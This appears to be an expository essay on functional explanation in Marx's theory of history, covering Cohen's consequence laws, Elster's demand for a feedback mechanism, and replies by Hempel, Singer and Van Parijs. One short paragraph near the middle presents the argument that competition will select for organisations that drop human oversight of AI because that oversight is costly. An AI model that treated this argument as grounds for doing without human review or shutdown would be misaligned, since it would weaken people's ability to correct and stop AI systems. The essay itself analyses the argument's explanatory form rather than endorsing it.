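# Functional explanation in historical materialism, Elster's critique, and the claim that competition will remove human oversight of AI

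## Marx's theory of history and the dispute over how it explains

Historical materialism is Karl Marx's theory of history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes it as the view that forms of society rise and fall as they first further and then impede the development of human productive power. Marx meant the theory to explain the laws and political institutions of whole epochs, such as feudalism and capitalism, as well as their economies. How it explains them is less clear. On one reading, Marx was giving functional explanations, which explain why something exists or persists by its effects. On this reading, a country has its property law because that law keeps a certain kind of economy going.

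This reading is G. A. Cohen's. Cohen (1941–2009), a philosopher from Montreal who taught in London and then Oxford, thought functional explanations could be sound. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, agreed that Marxists used such explanations but thought they should stop using them.

### What Cohen found in the 1859 Preface

The dispute centres on the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* (1859), where Marx summed up the "guiding principle" of his studies in a few paragraphs. People who produce their livelihood together, he wrote, enter into relations of production that do not depend on their will and that are "appropriate to a given stage" in the development of their productive forces. Together, these relations form the economic structure of the society, and a legal and political superstructure rises on it. At some point the forces outgrow the relations,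 which used to help production along but now hold it back (Marx's word is "fetters"). An era of social revolution then begins, in which sooner or later the superstructure changes too.

"Appropriate to" and "foundation" suggest that one thing explains another, but Marx did not specify what kind of explanation he meant. Sayer (1987), in *The Violence of Abstraction*, pointed out that the Preface does not define productive forces, and that Marx left most of the other key concepts undefined or defined them in terms of one another. Readers therefore have to work out what the theory claims before they can judge whether it is true.

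Cohen (1978), in *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, built his reading of Marx using the methods of analytic philosophy, which prizes fine distinctions and explicit argument. A short version of that reading opens *Analytical Marxism*, a collection of essays by Cohen, Elster and others edited by Roemer (1986). In that version, productive forces are whatever people use to produce: tools, machines, raw materials and premises, as well as workers' strength, skill and technical knowledge. Of these, knowledge has the most room to grow. Cohen measured the level of the forces by how much labour a society must use to meet its producers' inescapable physical needs. The less labour this takes, the higher the level and the larger the surplus of time for anything else.

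Relations of production are relations of power over these things. Who controls the worker's capacity to work, and who controls the tools? Cohen sorted the main kinds of producer in history by the answers, and admitted to some idealisation:

| Producer | Power over own labour power | Power over the means of production used |
|---|---|---|
| Slave | None | None |
| Serf | Some | Some |
| Proletarian (propertyless wage worker) | All | None |
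| Independent producer | All | All |

Together these relations make up the economic structure, or base. The base does not include the productive forces, though many readers of Marx had put them there. Cohen pictured them as the ground beneath the foundation. He defined the superstructure narrowly, including the legal system and the state but not art as such.

Given these definitions, the Preface yields three claims. One is the development thesis, which Cohen words as "the productive forces tend to grow in power throughout history". He based it on human nature and circumstances: people live in scarcity, and they are intelligent enough to find better ways of producing and rational enough to adopt them. The words "tend to" are important because there are exceptions. Wolff (2011) recounts in his memoir of Cohen, *Gerald Allan Cohen*, that the philosopher Joshua Cohen, reviewing the book in 1982,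 cited long periods in which the forces declined, most notably after the fall of the Roman Empire.

The primacy thesis is that the level of the productive forces explains which relations of production a society has, to a far greater extent than the relations explain the level. In *Rationality and Class Struggle*, Levine and Wright (1980) break Cohen's argument for this thesis into steps and show why it needs the development thesis. Cohen starts from the claim that a given level of the forces is compatible with only some relations of production. In his example, computer technology is incompatible with slavery because workers educated enough to run it would also be able to revolt and win. But compatibility alone gives neither the forces nor the relations priority, since slavery rules out advanced technology as much as advanced technology rules out slavery. The development thesis gives the forces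 priority by adding that they keep growing. They therefore sooner or later reach a level at which the existing relations hold them back, and since people will not put up with that forever, the relations give way to others that suit further growth.

Cohen matched kinds of society to rising levels of surplus. Societies with no surplus have no classes, and those with some surplus are precapitalist class societies. Capitalism needs a moderately high surplus, and a classless society after capitalism needs a massive one. Levine and Wright call this scheme rough, and it is, since Cohen gave no criterion for where "some" ends and "moderately high" begins. They also doubt that relations of production change as reliably as the argument requires, because a class may have every interest in new relations but lack the organisation to win them.

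Cohen's third claim is that the economic structure explains the character of the superstructure. (Wolff uses "primacy thesis" for this claim and the one about forces and relations taken together. In the sentence that Levine and Wright quote from Cohen's book, the name covers forces and relations only.)

### The puzzle about law

Cohen's essay in Roemer's volume considers a capitalist who owns a factory. If other people try to take it from him, he can rely largely on the law, backed by the might of the state. He has power over the factory because he has a legal right to it. Cohen fully accepts that wherever people generally obey the law, a person's economic powers come from his or her legal rights. But rights belong to the superstructure and powers to the base, so the superstructure seems to explain the base, which is the reverse of what Marx claimed.

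The political theorist John Plamenatz had raised an older objection about definition. He argued that nobody can describe economic relations without legal terms, since a proletarian is by definition someone with a right to sell his labour, which a slave lacks. Wolff recounts that Cohen answered him in a 1970 paper by describing the base in terms of powers alone, which is why Cohen's table of producers lists powers rather than rights. This let Cohen identify the base without mentioning law, but it did not address law's influence on the economy. If anything, it made that influence easier to see, because once rights are distinguished from powers, one can observe rights producing powers.

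The same problem arises with the relations of production, which are supposed to follow from the productive forces yet plainly shape them. For example, a capitalist in a competitive market has to keep investing in better machinery, while a lord who lives off his serfs is under much less pressure to do so.

Marxists responded to this problem in various ways. Friedrich Engels, Marx's collaborator, wrote of determination "in the last resort" and left the phrase unexplained. Others held that the base limits what kind of superstructure is possible. Cohen replied that the superstructure also limits the base, so the limits give neither of them priority. He accepted that law affects the economy and made that effect part of the explanation. In his view, the individual capitalist does get his power from his right, but that right belongs to a whole structure of rights, which exists because it sustains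 a matching structure of economic power. Legal systems, on this view, rise and fall as they sustain or frustrate forms of economy.

The influence of law on the economy is then no longer an objection to the theory. The theory requires that influence, because it explains a legal system by its effect on the economy. Cohen explained the relations of production in the same way, by their effect on the productive forces. A society has certain relations of production because, at its present level of technology, they are the ones that will raise that level further. He allowed for a lag, since a ruling class has an interest in keeping relations that no longer help technology advance.

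This argument is about what Marx's theory must be if it is to be consistent, and Cohen said he knew no other way to make it consistent. It gives no reason to believe that any actual legal system exists because of its economic effects. Cohen sharply criticized fellow Marxists on this point, because once they had satisfied themselves that a state policy served capitalism, they assumed without further argument that they had explained it.

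### Causal, intentional and functional explanation

In his essay in Roemer's volume, Elster distinguishes three kinds of explanation. A causal explanation cites what came before and brought the thing about. For example, a match lit because someone struck it. An intentional explanation cites the consequences someone had in mind. A woman takes an umbrella because she expects rain and wants to stay dry, and this explains her action even if it doesn't rain. A functional explanation cites actual consequences, intended or not, which in Elster's usage must also benefit someone or something. For example, birds have hollow bones because hollow bones make flying easier.

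The birds are Cohen's example. Levine and Wright take a social one from the anthropologist Bronislaw Malinowski's work on the Trobriand Islands in the Pacific. The islanders had magic rituals connected with dangerous kinds of fishing. Malinowski explained the rituals by their effect, which was to reduce fear and anxiety enough for people to go out and fish. This explanation can hold even if no islander ever performed a ritual in order to calm down.

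These kinds of explanation can give rival answers to one question, such as why England had its first Statute of Labourers, a law to hold down wages. Marx dates it from 1349, when plague had killed much of the population. The obvious causal explanation is that workers had become scarce and therefore expensive. An intentional explanation would cite what employers hoped to gain. In a passage of *Capital* that Cohen quotes, Marx called the plague a mere pretext, on the ground that such legislation lasted for centuries after the pretext had gone. Cohen takes the remark as a hint that Marx was thinking functionally, and that such laws lasted because of their continuing effects on society. The remark is weak evidence for that reading. Something other than the plague must have kept the laws going, but it could have been inertia, or employers who knew what they wanted.

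Unlike the other kinds of explanation, a functional explanation cites something that comes after what it explains. The match is struck before the flame appears, and the woman expects something before she picks up the umbrella, but a bird must have the bones that flight explains before it can fly. Both Cohen's account of functional explanation and Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism, a causal process by which an effect helps to produce or maintain its own cause, have to deal with this order.

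### The exchange, 1978 to 2000

Cohen's book came out in 1978, and Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens*, a study of rationality, in 1979. Their direct exchange began in 1980 in the journal *Political Studies*, where Elster criticised Cohen's theory and Cohen replied. In 1982 the argument filled more than half of *Theory and Society*'s Volume 11, Issue 4. In it, Elster argued that Marxists should give up functional explanation and take up game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose. Cohen replied, and four commentaries by other writers followed. Cohen published another paper on functional explanation in *Inquiry* the same year, and Elster's *Making Sense of Marx* appeared in 1985.

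Cohen and Elster were both core members of a group of scholars that first met in 1979 and went on meeting for years. Roemer, another member, called their kind of work analytical Marxism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism* treats the debates that Elster set off in the 1980s as the second round of a longer controversy over methodological individualism, the view that social phenomena should be explained through the actions, beliefs and desires of individuals. Roemer described the disagreement between Elster and Cohen more narrowly. He wrote that both accepted the importance of grounding historical change in the rational behaviour of individuals, but that they differed over whether one must understand the mechanism at that level before one can count an event as explained.

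Cohen (2000) published an expanded edition of *Karl Marx's Theory of History*, with added chapters on his reservations. He had been sure that Marx's theory was correct while writing the original. Wolff reports that after finishing it, Cohen did not know how to tell whether the theory was true, though he did not exactly think it false.

The current claim that competition will remove human oversight of AI also explains an arrangement by its effects, and it is similarly difficult to tell whether that explanation is correct. Keeping people able to review, correct or stop what an AI system does takes time and money. According to the argument, organisations without such oversight will therefore outgrow or outlast those that keep it, so competition will select for organisations without it.

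## Cohen's account of what a functional explanation says

In Cohen's vocabulary, a function-statement assigns a function to something, such as "the function of the heart is to pump blood." A functional explanation adds the claim that the thing is there because it performs that function. People easily move from one to the other, but a function-statement can be true even when the corresponding functional explanation is false.

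Cohen imagines ten communities without a god, all close to falling apart for want of a religion. A prophet visits each of them. One community accepts his teaching and survives, and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, and their religion holds them together, but they took it up because they liked the look of the prophet. Their need does not explain why they converted. (It does help to explain something else, namely why every community still in existence has a religion.)

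Some sociologists have wrongly concluded that nothing can ever be explained by its function, while others have wrongly assumed that finding a thing's function is enough to explain it. Cohen's example of the second mistake is the American sociologist Robert Merton's discussion of the Hawthorne experiment, a study of factory workers. Morale and output rose during the study because the workers enjoyed being studied. Merton called this benefit a function of the experiment, but it does not explain why the experiment took place.

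The philosopher Larry Wright held that "the function of X is to do F" means, in part, "X is there because it does F", so that every function-statement is an explanation. Cohen takes no side on what the word "function" means. He argues only that speakers sometimes intend such statements as explanations, and that we can tell when they do from the objections they accept. For example, a man remarks that a cow's long tail serves to keep flies off its hairy back. He adds that the pig has a smooth back and a little curly tail, while the wild boar has a hairy back and a proper tail. His friend replies that the elk is hairy but has a short tail. The elk is a problem for the man because he was trying to explain why the cow has a long tail. If he had only been mentioning a benefit, the elk would be irrelevant, since a long tail is useful to the cow whether or not elks have one.

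Cohen compares explaining something by its function with a more familiar case, explaining an event by what came before it. Saying that one event came before another does not by itself explain the later one. At a circus, the clowns may come on before the seals without being the reason for the seals' act. But "it happened after that" does explain an event when a general law connects events of the two kinds. Cohen proposes that statements about a thing's function likewise explain when a law of a special form supports them.

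### One conditional inside another

Cohen calls the law behind a functional explanation a consequence law. It has the form [if (if E then F) then E], where E is the thing to be explained and F is its effect. In words, whenever E would bring about F, E comes about. For the rain dance, an example Cohen takes from the anthropological literature, the law would be that whenever performing a rain dance would shortly afterwards make a society more cohesive, the society performs one. For the birds, it would be that whenever hollow bones would make a kind of animal better at flying, animals of that kind come to have them.

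Cohen uses a separate symbol for the inner conditional in [if (if E then F) then E], to mean that E *would cause* F if it occurred. He needs it because in elementary logic "if E then F" counts as true whenever E is false, which would make the whole formula equivalent to E alone, whatever F is. He admits in a note that not all his more logical colleagues accepted his formal version, and that they were still arguing about it as the book went to press.

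On this reading, most candidate consequence laws are false. Lightning would nearly always cause thunder if it struck, yet on most days it does not strike. So there is no law that lightning occurs whenever it would cause thunder, and nobody can explain lightning by its tendency to produce thunder. Cohen also considers a fragile glass, which would break if struck hard enough. If it were a law that fragile things are more likely to be struck, a glass's fragility could help explain why someone struck it. No such law holds for glasses, but Cohen sees nothing wrong with the form of the explanation.

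The laws about dances and bones are also false as they stand. Many societies that might gain from a rain dance do not hold one. Cohen replies that ordinary causal explanations have the same problem. George lay awake because he drank four cups of coffee, although not everyone who drinks four cups lies awake. The explanation relies on a law sketch, which covers anyone who drinks that much and is like George in the relevant respects, and Cohen argues that a functional explanation may rest on a law sketch as well. The comparison is fair, but it weakens the test, because until someone says which respects are relevant, a defender can set aside any counterexample as not relevantly similar.

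### Why the effect does not come before its cause

G. A. Cohen quotes the sociologist Percy Cohen's objection that functional explanations defy logic because they use a consequence to explain its own cause. He agrees that what comes later cannot explain what came earlier, but he argues that a functional explanation cites a fact that already held beforehand. Suppose that factories in some industry have grown and that their size has cut their costs. On his account, they grew because the industry was already one in which growth *would* cut costs. It would be wrong to say that they grew because costs fell, and closer to the truth, but still not right, to say that they grew because growing cut costs.

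A dispositional fact is a fact about what would happen if something else did. Sugar is soluble before anyone drops it into tea. Similarly, it can be true of an industry that larger factories would be cheaper to run, even when all its factories are still small. Cohen's full statement of the law is that if E at time t1 would bring about F at t2, then E occurs at t3, where neither t2 nor t3 is earlier than t1. F may come last, because the explanation does not depend on F having happened.

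Cohen uses a non-functional case to show why people mention the effect at all. Someone asks why a man looked so terrible yesterday and hears that he died of cancer today. Today's death did not cause yesterday's appearance, but the questioner can infer from it that the man already had cancer yesterday and that the cancer made him look terrible. Likewise, when an anthropologist mentions the cohesion that followed a rain dance, the listener can infer that the society was already in a state in which a dance would have this effect. The explanation is that this state led to the dance.

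In biology, too, the truth of a functional explanation depends on the time it refers to. "This cow has a long tail because long tails are good for swatting flies" is true, if sketchy, when it refers to how tails helped earlier cows. It is false if it refers to how the tail helps this cow today, since she would still have it if all flies vanished overnight. Present usefulness is evidence for the explanation only because surroundings change slowly, so what is useful now was probably useful before.

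Rendueles (2006), in *Explicación funcional y sociología popular*, doubts whether dispositional facts can support this kind of explanation. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who thought that we judge a sentence like "if it rained, the harvest would improve" by supposing the first half is true and asking how convincing the second half then seems. Claims about sugar have a firmer basis, because calling a dry lump soluble means that it has the same inner structure as lumps that have dissolved. For the dance, Rendueles points out, we may have only a vague description of social cohesion. His objection is a good reason to ask what feature of a society makes the inner conditional true. But people knew that sugar was soluble long before they knew its structure, and they were not wrong to say that it dissolved because it was soluble.

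### The two Marxian claims

Cohen wrote in his 1982 *Inquiry* paper, as quoted by the socialist magazine Left Voice, that "the economic structure has the function of developing the productive forces", and that the superstructure has the function of stabilising the economic structure. By his own distinction, these are function-statements, and one has to supply the law to turn them into explanations.

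| What the claim explains | E | F | Dispositional fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations of production | A society has relations of a certain kind | Its productive forces get the fullest scope for use and growth | At its present level of technology, those relations would give the forces that scope |
| Superstructure | A society has laws and political institutions of a certain kind | Its economic structure stays stable | Given its present economic structure, those laws and institutions would keep it stable |

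The last column shows why the productive forces have priority. The state of technology determines which relations would develop it further, and the economic structure in turn determines which laws would stabilise that structure.

Cohen applies the same pattern to ideas. On his reading of Marx, Protestantism arose when it did because it was suited to encouraging enterprise and work discipline at a time when relations between capital and labour were best able to develop new productive power. Marx remarked that Protestantism helped capital along merely by turning most of the traditional holidays into working days. Taken alone, this describes only an effect of the religion, but Cohen thinks Marx was also partly explaining why the religion arose.

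The claims also set no limit on how long after it would first have been useful E may come about. Allowing some delay suits Cohen's view that a ruling class can hold on to outdated relations for a while. But if a society keeps unsuitable relations for three centuries, the claims give no way to tell whether this is a counterexample or a long delay. Unless a defender gives some idea of the time allowed, no stretch of unsuitable relations can count against the law, and it becomes very hard to find out whether the claims are true.

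### If something else would have done as well

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel raised a difficulty for most functional explanations. The Hopi, a people of the American Southwest, hold ceremonies to bring rain, and anthropologists have explained these by their effect of strengthening the group's identity. Hempel replied that some other ceremony might have strengthened it equally well. If the rain ceremonies have such alternatives, called functional equivalents, their effect on group identity does not explain why the Hopi hold them rather than one of the others.

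Hempel held that to explain something is to deduce it, or at least make it probable, from laws and particular facts. He reconstructed a functional explanation as starting from the premise that a system is working properly and can do so only if some need is met. It follows that something meets the need, but not what. Cohen thinks the reconstruction would fail even if the deduction were valid. Mammals can live only where there is oxygen, and mammals exist, so there is oxygen in the atmosphere. This reasoning is valid, but nobody would accept it as an explanation of why there is oxygen.

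If a consequence law is true and a rain dance would strengthen the group, it follows that the group performs a rain dance. This inference does not require the premise that the group survives or that only a rain dance would serve. In a course handout, *Discussion Issues on Functional Explanations*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman asks whether the explanation of birds' hollow bones would be refuted if birds could fly with solid ones. On Cohen's account it would not, since hollow bones could still make flying easier and birds could still have them for that reason. But the law is harder to believe if other ceremonies would bind the group just as well and the group does not hold them, because it is then unclear why the same effect should be enough to bring about a rain dance.

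Cohen has three replies, each a fallback in case the previous one fails. First, there may be fewer substitutes than it seems. A ritual that unites another tribe might not unite the Hopi, because perhaps a ritual binds people only if it belongs to their own tradition. Second, if an unfamiliar ritual would work, one can add a condition to the law, so that a ritual takes place if it would strengthen the group and is also traditional. The benefit is then only part of the explanation. The same is true in biology, where a useful trait spreads only if genetic variation has produced it, and many traits that would have been useful never appeared. Third, one can explain less. The need for cohesion may explain why the Hopi hold some binding ceremony, and their history may explain why it is a rain dance. Hempel himself had insisted that no explanation covers every feature of an event. People who ask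 why a glass broke, for example, seldom care about the shape of the pieces.

These replies are logically sound, but each has a drawback. Someone who denies that there are substitutes has to find out what effects other rituals would have among the Hopi. Adding conditions to a law is harmless when there is independent evidence for them, but without it, anyone can save any law by adding conditions until it fits the one case being explained. The last reply answers a broader question instead of the original one.

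Cohen has to give the broader answer for part of Marx's history. He argues that the size of the surplus explains why a society had classes but was not yet capitalist, but not why some of these societies had slaves and others serfs. He notes that Marx traced the beginnings of serfdom partly to military causes, and suggests that differences in the kind of technology, such as a need for irrigation, might account for some of the variety. The claim about the superstructure has the same difficulty. Capitalist economies have been stable under both monarchies and republics, so their need for stability might explain why they all have laws that protect capitalist property, but it can hardly explain why a particular one is a monarchy.

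### Peter Singer on giraffes

Cohen relied on biology to show that some functional explanations are true. In his example, giraffes with necks just under two metres long eat acacia leaves. The trees are tall enough that giraffes with longer necks would be more likely to survive, and later generations have longer necks. If Darwin was right, the fact that longer necks would have helped the earlier giraffes survive helps to explain why the later ones have them. Cohen regards Darwin's theory as an elaboration of the functional explanation, a fuller account of how it works. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's older theory of evolution was a competing elaboration.

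The philosopher Peter Singer reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* in December 1979 and accused Cohen of sharing a "popular misconception" about evolution. The magazine printed a letter from Cohen, with Singer's answer, in February 1980. Cohen wrote that everyone knew before Darwin that long necks help giraffes, and that Darwin added the mechanism. But he argued that the mechanism vindicated the older explanation. He said Darwin had believed that organisms have useful features because they are useful before he worked out how this could be, and did not believe in design at the time.

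Singer reread the pages and withdrew the charge, but now said that Cohen's error was "more sophisticated". He argued that once we have Darwin's theory, we do not need to speak of the function of long necks or their "value to the species". We can simply describe how differences in neck length among earlier giraffes affected their ability to survive and reproduce.

Singer is clearly right that natural selection favours what helps its bearers to leave descendants, whether or not the species gains. Cohen's wording was loose, but he could correct it without giving up his case. It is harder to say who is right about function. Singer's replacement still explains long necks by what long necks did, which is all that many people mean by a functional explanation, but it leaves out the "would", the dispositional fact about what longer necks would do. Cohen answers this in his book, where he imagines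 a sceptic who says that the trees made the necks grow, rather than any dispositional fact. He asks what about the trees had this result, and replies that with trees of that height, giraffes with longer necks do better.

So the dispositional fact is part of the explanation, but it is not enough by itself. Wings might also have helped giraffes reach the leaves, but no giraffe has wings, because selection can only act on variants that occur. For selection to favor longer necks, some animals must already have them and actually leave more young. In a case like this, the law "whenever E would bring about F, E comes about" omits an intermediate step, in which E occurs in some instances and F follows.

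Cohen later changed his position. In the book he had treated functional explanations as one kind of consequence explanation, his name for any explanation of a thing by its propensity to have a certain effect. A consequence explanation was functional if the effect was good for something. In principle the effect could also be harmful. Someone who believed in an unconscious drive to self-destruction might explain what a patient does by the harm it would do him, and Cohen was willing to call this a "dysfunctional explanation". In the 1982 paper he instead contrasted functional explanation with consequence explanation. He also questioned whether evolutionary biology supports functional explanations at all, which left historical materialism with less support from biology than the book had claimed. He went on to defend consequence explanation against philosophical doubts.

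### A recent classification

According to *How to Make a Functionalist Argument* (Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa, 2025), sociologists now mostly avoid the word "function" but still make functional arguments without saying so. The word's bad reputation comes largely from functionalism, the doctrine that the parts of a society support one another and the whole, as organs support a body. Cohen had already argued that one can explain an institution by its function without accepting this doctrine, and that Marxists should not accept it because they expect conflict and revolution.

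Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa sort the arguments by whether they explain why a thing is there or how something works. The first kind uses the thing's proper function, an effect that has led people to copy or keep things of its kind. The second uses the role functions of the parts. Someone who tightens a screw with a knife gives the knife a role function, but knives do not exist to tighten screws. Similarly, police surveillance depends on fingerprints, but this does not explain why people have them.

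Each question can be answered by two forms of argument. One can explain why a thing is there by a history of selection, as Max Weber did when he wrote that bureaucracy spread because it was technically superior to other ways of organising. Or one can build a simplified model to show why something like it would arise in many different histories. Such a model can show why drivers come to keep to one side of the road, but not why they keep left in one country and right in another. Cohen's last reply to Hempel reaches the same result. To explain how a thing works, one can describe what each part of a system contributes, as in a study of how a ship's crew finds its position, or show how something keeps adjusting towards a goal, as a thermostat does.

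Cohen reads Marx's two claims as claims about why things exist. A Marxist who described in detail how property law keeps a capitalist economy running would have given only the law's role function, without explaining why the law exists.

The stated purpose of the rain dance is to bring rain, which no dance has ever done. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call such an intended effect a phantom function, and it cannot explain why the ritual survives. In Cohen's terms, the inner conditional, that a dance would bring rain, is false. Anthropologists therefore looked to cohesion, an effect the dancers may not have had in mind. Elster went on to require that people neither intend nor recognise the effect used in a functional explanation. Castro Araújo and Restrepo Ochoa call this "an enormous mistake", because hardly any lasting practice has benefits that nobody involved notices. Cohen had no such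 requirement, and the factories in his example may have grown because their managers knew exactly what they would save.

They are stricter than Cohen on another point. They require anyone who claims that a thing has a proper function to specify the process of selection or reinforcement behind it, whereas Cohen held that one could have good grounds for the claim without any idea what the process was.

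## Elster's demand for a feedback mechanism

Elster, too, wanted to know the process before he accepted a functional explanation. He wrote in the London Review of Books that there is nothing absurd about explaining a thing by its consequences, provided one can describe the feedback mechanism. So once someone has named an effect, the next step is to ask how it sustains its cause.

### Five conditions

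For Elster, an effect Y explains an institution or pattern of behaviour X only if all of these statements are true:

1. Y is an effect of X.
2. Y benefits some group, Z.
3. The people who produce X do not intend Y.
4. The members of Z do not recognise that X brings them Y.
5. Y maintains X by a causal loop that passes through Z.

In Malinowski's example of the Trobriand islanders, X is the magic they perform before dangerous fishing, Y is the relief from fear, and Z is the fishermen. If the fishermen perform the magic to win over the gods, they do not intend to calm themselves. If they attribute their confidence to the gods' favour, they do not recognise that the ritual produced it. The remaining condition is a feedback loop. There would be one if, for example, a man who skipped the ritual felt uneasy at sea, fished badly and returned to the ritual next time without knowing why it helps.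 An observer could look for this by following men who skip the ritual. If nothing of the kind happens, the ritual continues for other reasons and the calm is only a side benefit.

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who wrote *Rationality and Class Struggle* with Levine, discussed cases like this in written replies to his students, *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9 Functional Explanation* (2004). One student suggested that fishing magic might also raise the status of the men who take the risks, which would help everyone who eats the fish. Wright answered that a ritual can have two functions without both of them explaining it, since one may be accidental. To tell which function explains the ritual, one has to find out which effect feeds back on it.

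The conditions about intention and recognition keep functional explanation separate from intentional explanation. If the islanders held their rituals to steady their nerves, that purpose would explain the rituals. The condition about benefit rules out vicious circles. Philippe Van Parijs's *El marxismo funcionalista rehabilitado* (1986), a Spanish translation of his comment on Elster in the 1982 symposium, mentions a man whose obesity keeps him from exercising, which keeps him obese. It would be odd to say that he is obese because obesity has the function of preventing exercise.

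People sometimes supply a mechanism by which X causes Y, when Elster is asking for one by which Y sustains X. Another of Wright's students recalled a cereal advertisement that cited a study in which children who ate breakfast did better at school. The advertisement credited blood sugar, but the student said that the children's social class explained the result. Wright pointed out that this dispute is about whether and how breakfast improves schoolwork. Elster is willing to assume that it does, and wants to know how doing well at school would lead children to keep eating breakfast.

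### Where most explanations stop

Elster shared Cohen's complaint about Marxists who treat a benefit as an explanation, and in the London Review of Books he extended it to social scientists in general. He thought they too often show that something has a beneficial effect and stop there. His examples include Marxist claims that crime, schooling and mental illness exist because they stabilise capitalism, by providing scapegoats or by turning children into docile workers.

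Suppose that schools make children docile and that employers gain from it. If employers paid for the schools in order to get docile workers, their intention explains the schools, and a historian could look for evidence of it in letters and minutes. If they had no such intention, someone has to show how the employers' gains help to keep schools of this kind open. Saying that docile workers are good for capitalism doesn't establish either explanation.

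Some of these explanations fail before the question of a feedback mechanism arises. Marxists have argued that divisions of race, religion and language persist because they divide the working class and so help its rulers. Elster replied that such divisions can split capitalists as well as workers. Workers and capitalists in an outlying region may join forces against those at the centre, and it is then no longer clear that the rulers benefit.

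Elster had not softened much by *Explaining Social Behavior* (Elster, 2007), where he writes that the social sciences can rely on functional explanation only in very few cases. He rejects the idea that blood feuds exist because they keep populations at a sustainable size. He also doubts that people tip waiters because customers can monitor a waiter more efficiently than the owner can. The benefit of tipping is believable, since a customer does see how the waiter behaves. But that benefit gives a visitor to a foreign city no reason to tip a waiter he will never meet again, and the explanation does not show how the owner's savings would give him one.

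Wright uses Marx's theory of commodity fetishism to show exactly what Elster objects to. Commodity fetishism is the illusion by which people in a market economy mistake relations between people for relations between things. Elster does not object to an account of how the economy produces this illusion. He can also accept that the illusion makes capitalism more stable, as long as this effect is an accident. He objects only to the further claim that the illusion exists partly *because* it makes capitalism more stable.

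### The weak, main and strong paradigms

In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), Elster sorted functionalist claims into three paradigms of increasing strength. The weak functional paradigm, as quoted in the blog post *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), is that an institution or pattern of behaviour often benefits some dominant economic or political structure, though the actors do not intend these benefits and the beneficiaries do not trace them to that behaviour. Sociologists call such benefits latent functions. The main functional paradigm adds that when an institution has a latent function, that function explains the institution. The strong functional paradigm is that all institutions have latent functions that explain them.

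Hardly anyone would dispute the weak paradigm, which is only the claim that unnoticed benefits are common. The main paradigm adds that these benefits explain the behaviour or institutions that produce them. This presupposes that the causal loop in Elster's conditions exists wherever a benefit is unintended and unrecognised.

Van Parijs agreed that nobody can seriously defend the main or the strong paradigm, but he noted that nobody can defend their counterparts in biology either. Biologists accept that natural selection may not yet have had its full effect on a trait, and that a trait may have good effects, such as helping a group survive, that don't help explain why it exists. If biology can do without the claim that every benefit explains its source, so can sociology. A defender of functional explanation needs only a mechanism by which *some* of an institution's effects help to sustain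 it.

Elster replies that sociology generally lacks such a feedback mechanism. Biology has natural selection, but he thought nothing in society resembled it closely enough except competition between firms in a market.

### The interests of the capitalist state

Elster's main example of what happens when theorists don't have to describe the feedback loop is Marxist theories of the state. These theories hold that the state in a capitalist society acts as it does because its actions serve capitalist interests. In a summary by one of Wright's students, Elster asks whose interests these are. They may be those of the individual capitalist, who wants profit whatever the consequences; those of the capitalist class, which sometimes has to curb the greed of individual capitalists; or those of capital, meaning the system as a whole, which sometimes has to be distanced from the capitalist class to look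 legitimate.

A Marxist can say that a government serves capital whether or not it limits the working day. If it refuses, employers can go on demanding long hours, which he can say serves individual capitalists, while he can say that a limit serves the capitalist class. Van Parijs holds that shorter hours really were in the capitalists' long-term interest and that they knew it, but that each was caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where all would gain if everyone changed course but each would lose by going first. Even if the government passed a reform that every employer opposed and none ever gained from, the Marxist could still say that it served capital by making capitalism look fair.

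Any one of these explanations might be true, but the Marxist chooses which interest to cite after seeing the policy, so no policy could count against the theory. Elster thought this made the theory scientifically uninteresting. To make it testable, a Marxist would have to say in advance when the state will side with the class against its members, or with capital against the class.

Elster's conditions also make it harder for a Marxist to switch between the interests of individual capitalists, the capitalist class and capital, because each interest requires a different feedback loop. An individual capitalist who profits from a policy can give money to the politicians who support it. A class can do this only if it has an organisation that acts for it. Capital, meaning the whole economic system, cannot donate or lobby. If a policy persists because it preserves the legitimacy of capitalism, the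 loop must run through people or organisations whose conduct changes when legitimacy falls, and the Marxist has to identify them.

Van Parijs conceded that writers switch between interests to protect the claim that a policy must somehow be good for capitalism, but he did not think this discredits every such explanation. He is right that bad arguments do not make a conclusion false. Still, a writer who switches interests to escape a counterexample has no evidence left for the conclusion.

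### One step backwards, two steps forwards

Another way to escape a counterexample is to appeal to the long run. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Elster accused Marxists of "manipulating the time perspective" and summed up their reasoning as "Heads I win, tails you lose". If the state acts against the short-term interests of capitalists, they say that it is safeguarding the capitalists' long-term interests.

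He thought that this was inconsistent as well as arbitrary. Suppose that a state policy lasts if it benefits the capitalist class and is dropped if it harms them. If the policy hurts them first and helps them only later, the early losses should lead to its removal before the gains arrive. A farmer can go hungry in winter to save seed for the spring because he can imagine the harvest, but a feedback mechanism responds only to effects that have already happened. Elster concluded that only intentional actors can take one step backwards to take two steps forwards. Anyone who says that the state accepts losses now for the sake of capitalism later must therefore suppose that somebody planned it, and Elster saw no evidence of such plans.

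Van Parijs remarks that explaining an institution as someone's plan is respectable as a method. In pamphlets and speeches, Marxists often do seem to mean that the ruling class set up an institution on purpose. Academic Marxists mostly wanted to avoid this claim, which the French philosopher Louis Althusser dismissed as explanation by a clique. They therefore had to appeal to unintended benefits and, if Elster is right, had no account of how those benefits could explain anything.

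Van Parijs gave a counterexample to the argument about short and long runs. When a predator is near its nest, a lapwing pretends to be injured and draws the predator away. This lowers the adult bird's chances of survival in the short run but raises those of its young in the long run. No bird planned this, yet natural selection has favoured it. So long-term benefits can outweigh short-term costs without anyone intending them to.

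The lapwing example refutes Elster's sweeping wording, but it does less damage to his argument about the state. The risk to the parent and the gain to the chicks recur in every generation, so selection acts on the balance between them. A welfare programme could be similar if every year it both costs employers money and prevents strikes. Elster's objection is strong against a policy that brings only losses for twenty years before it brings any gain. Even then, it holds only if capitalists can repeal the policy within those twenty years. If the policy is very hard to repeal, the gains may arrive in time to win it new supporters.

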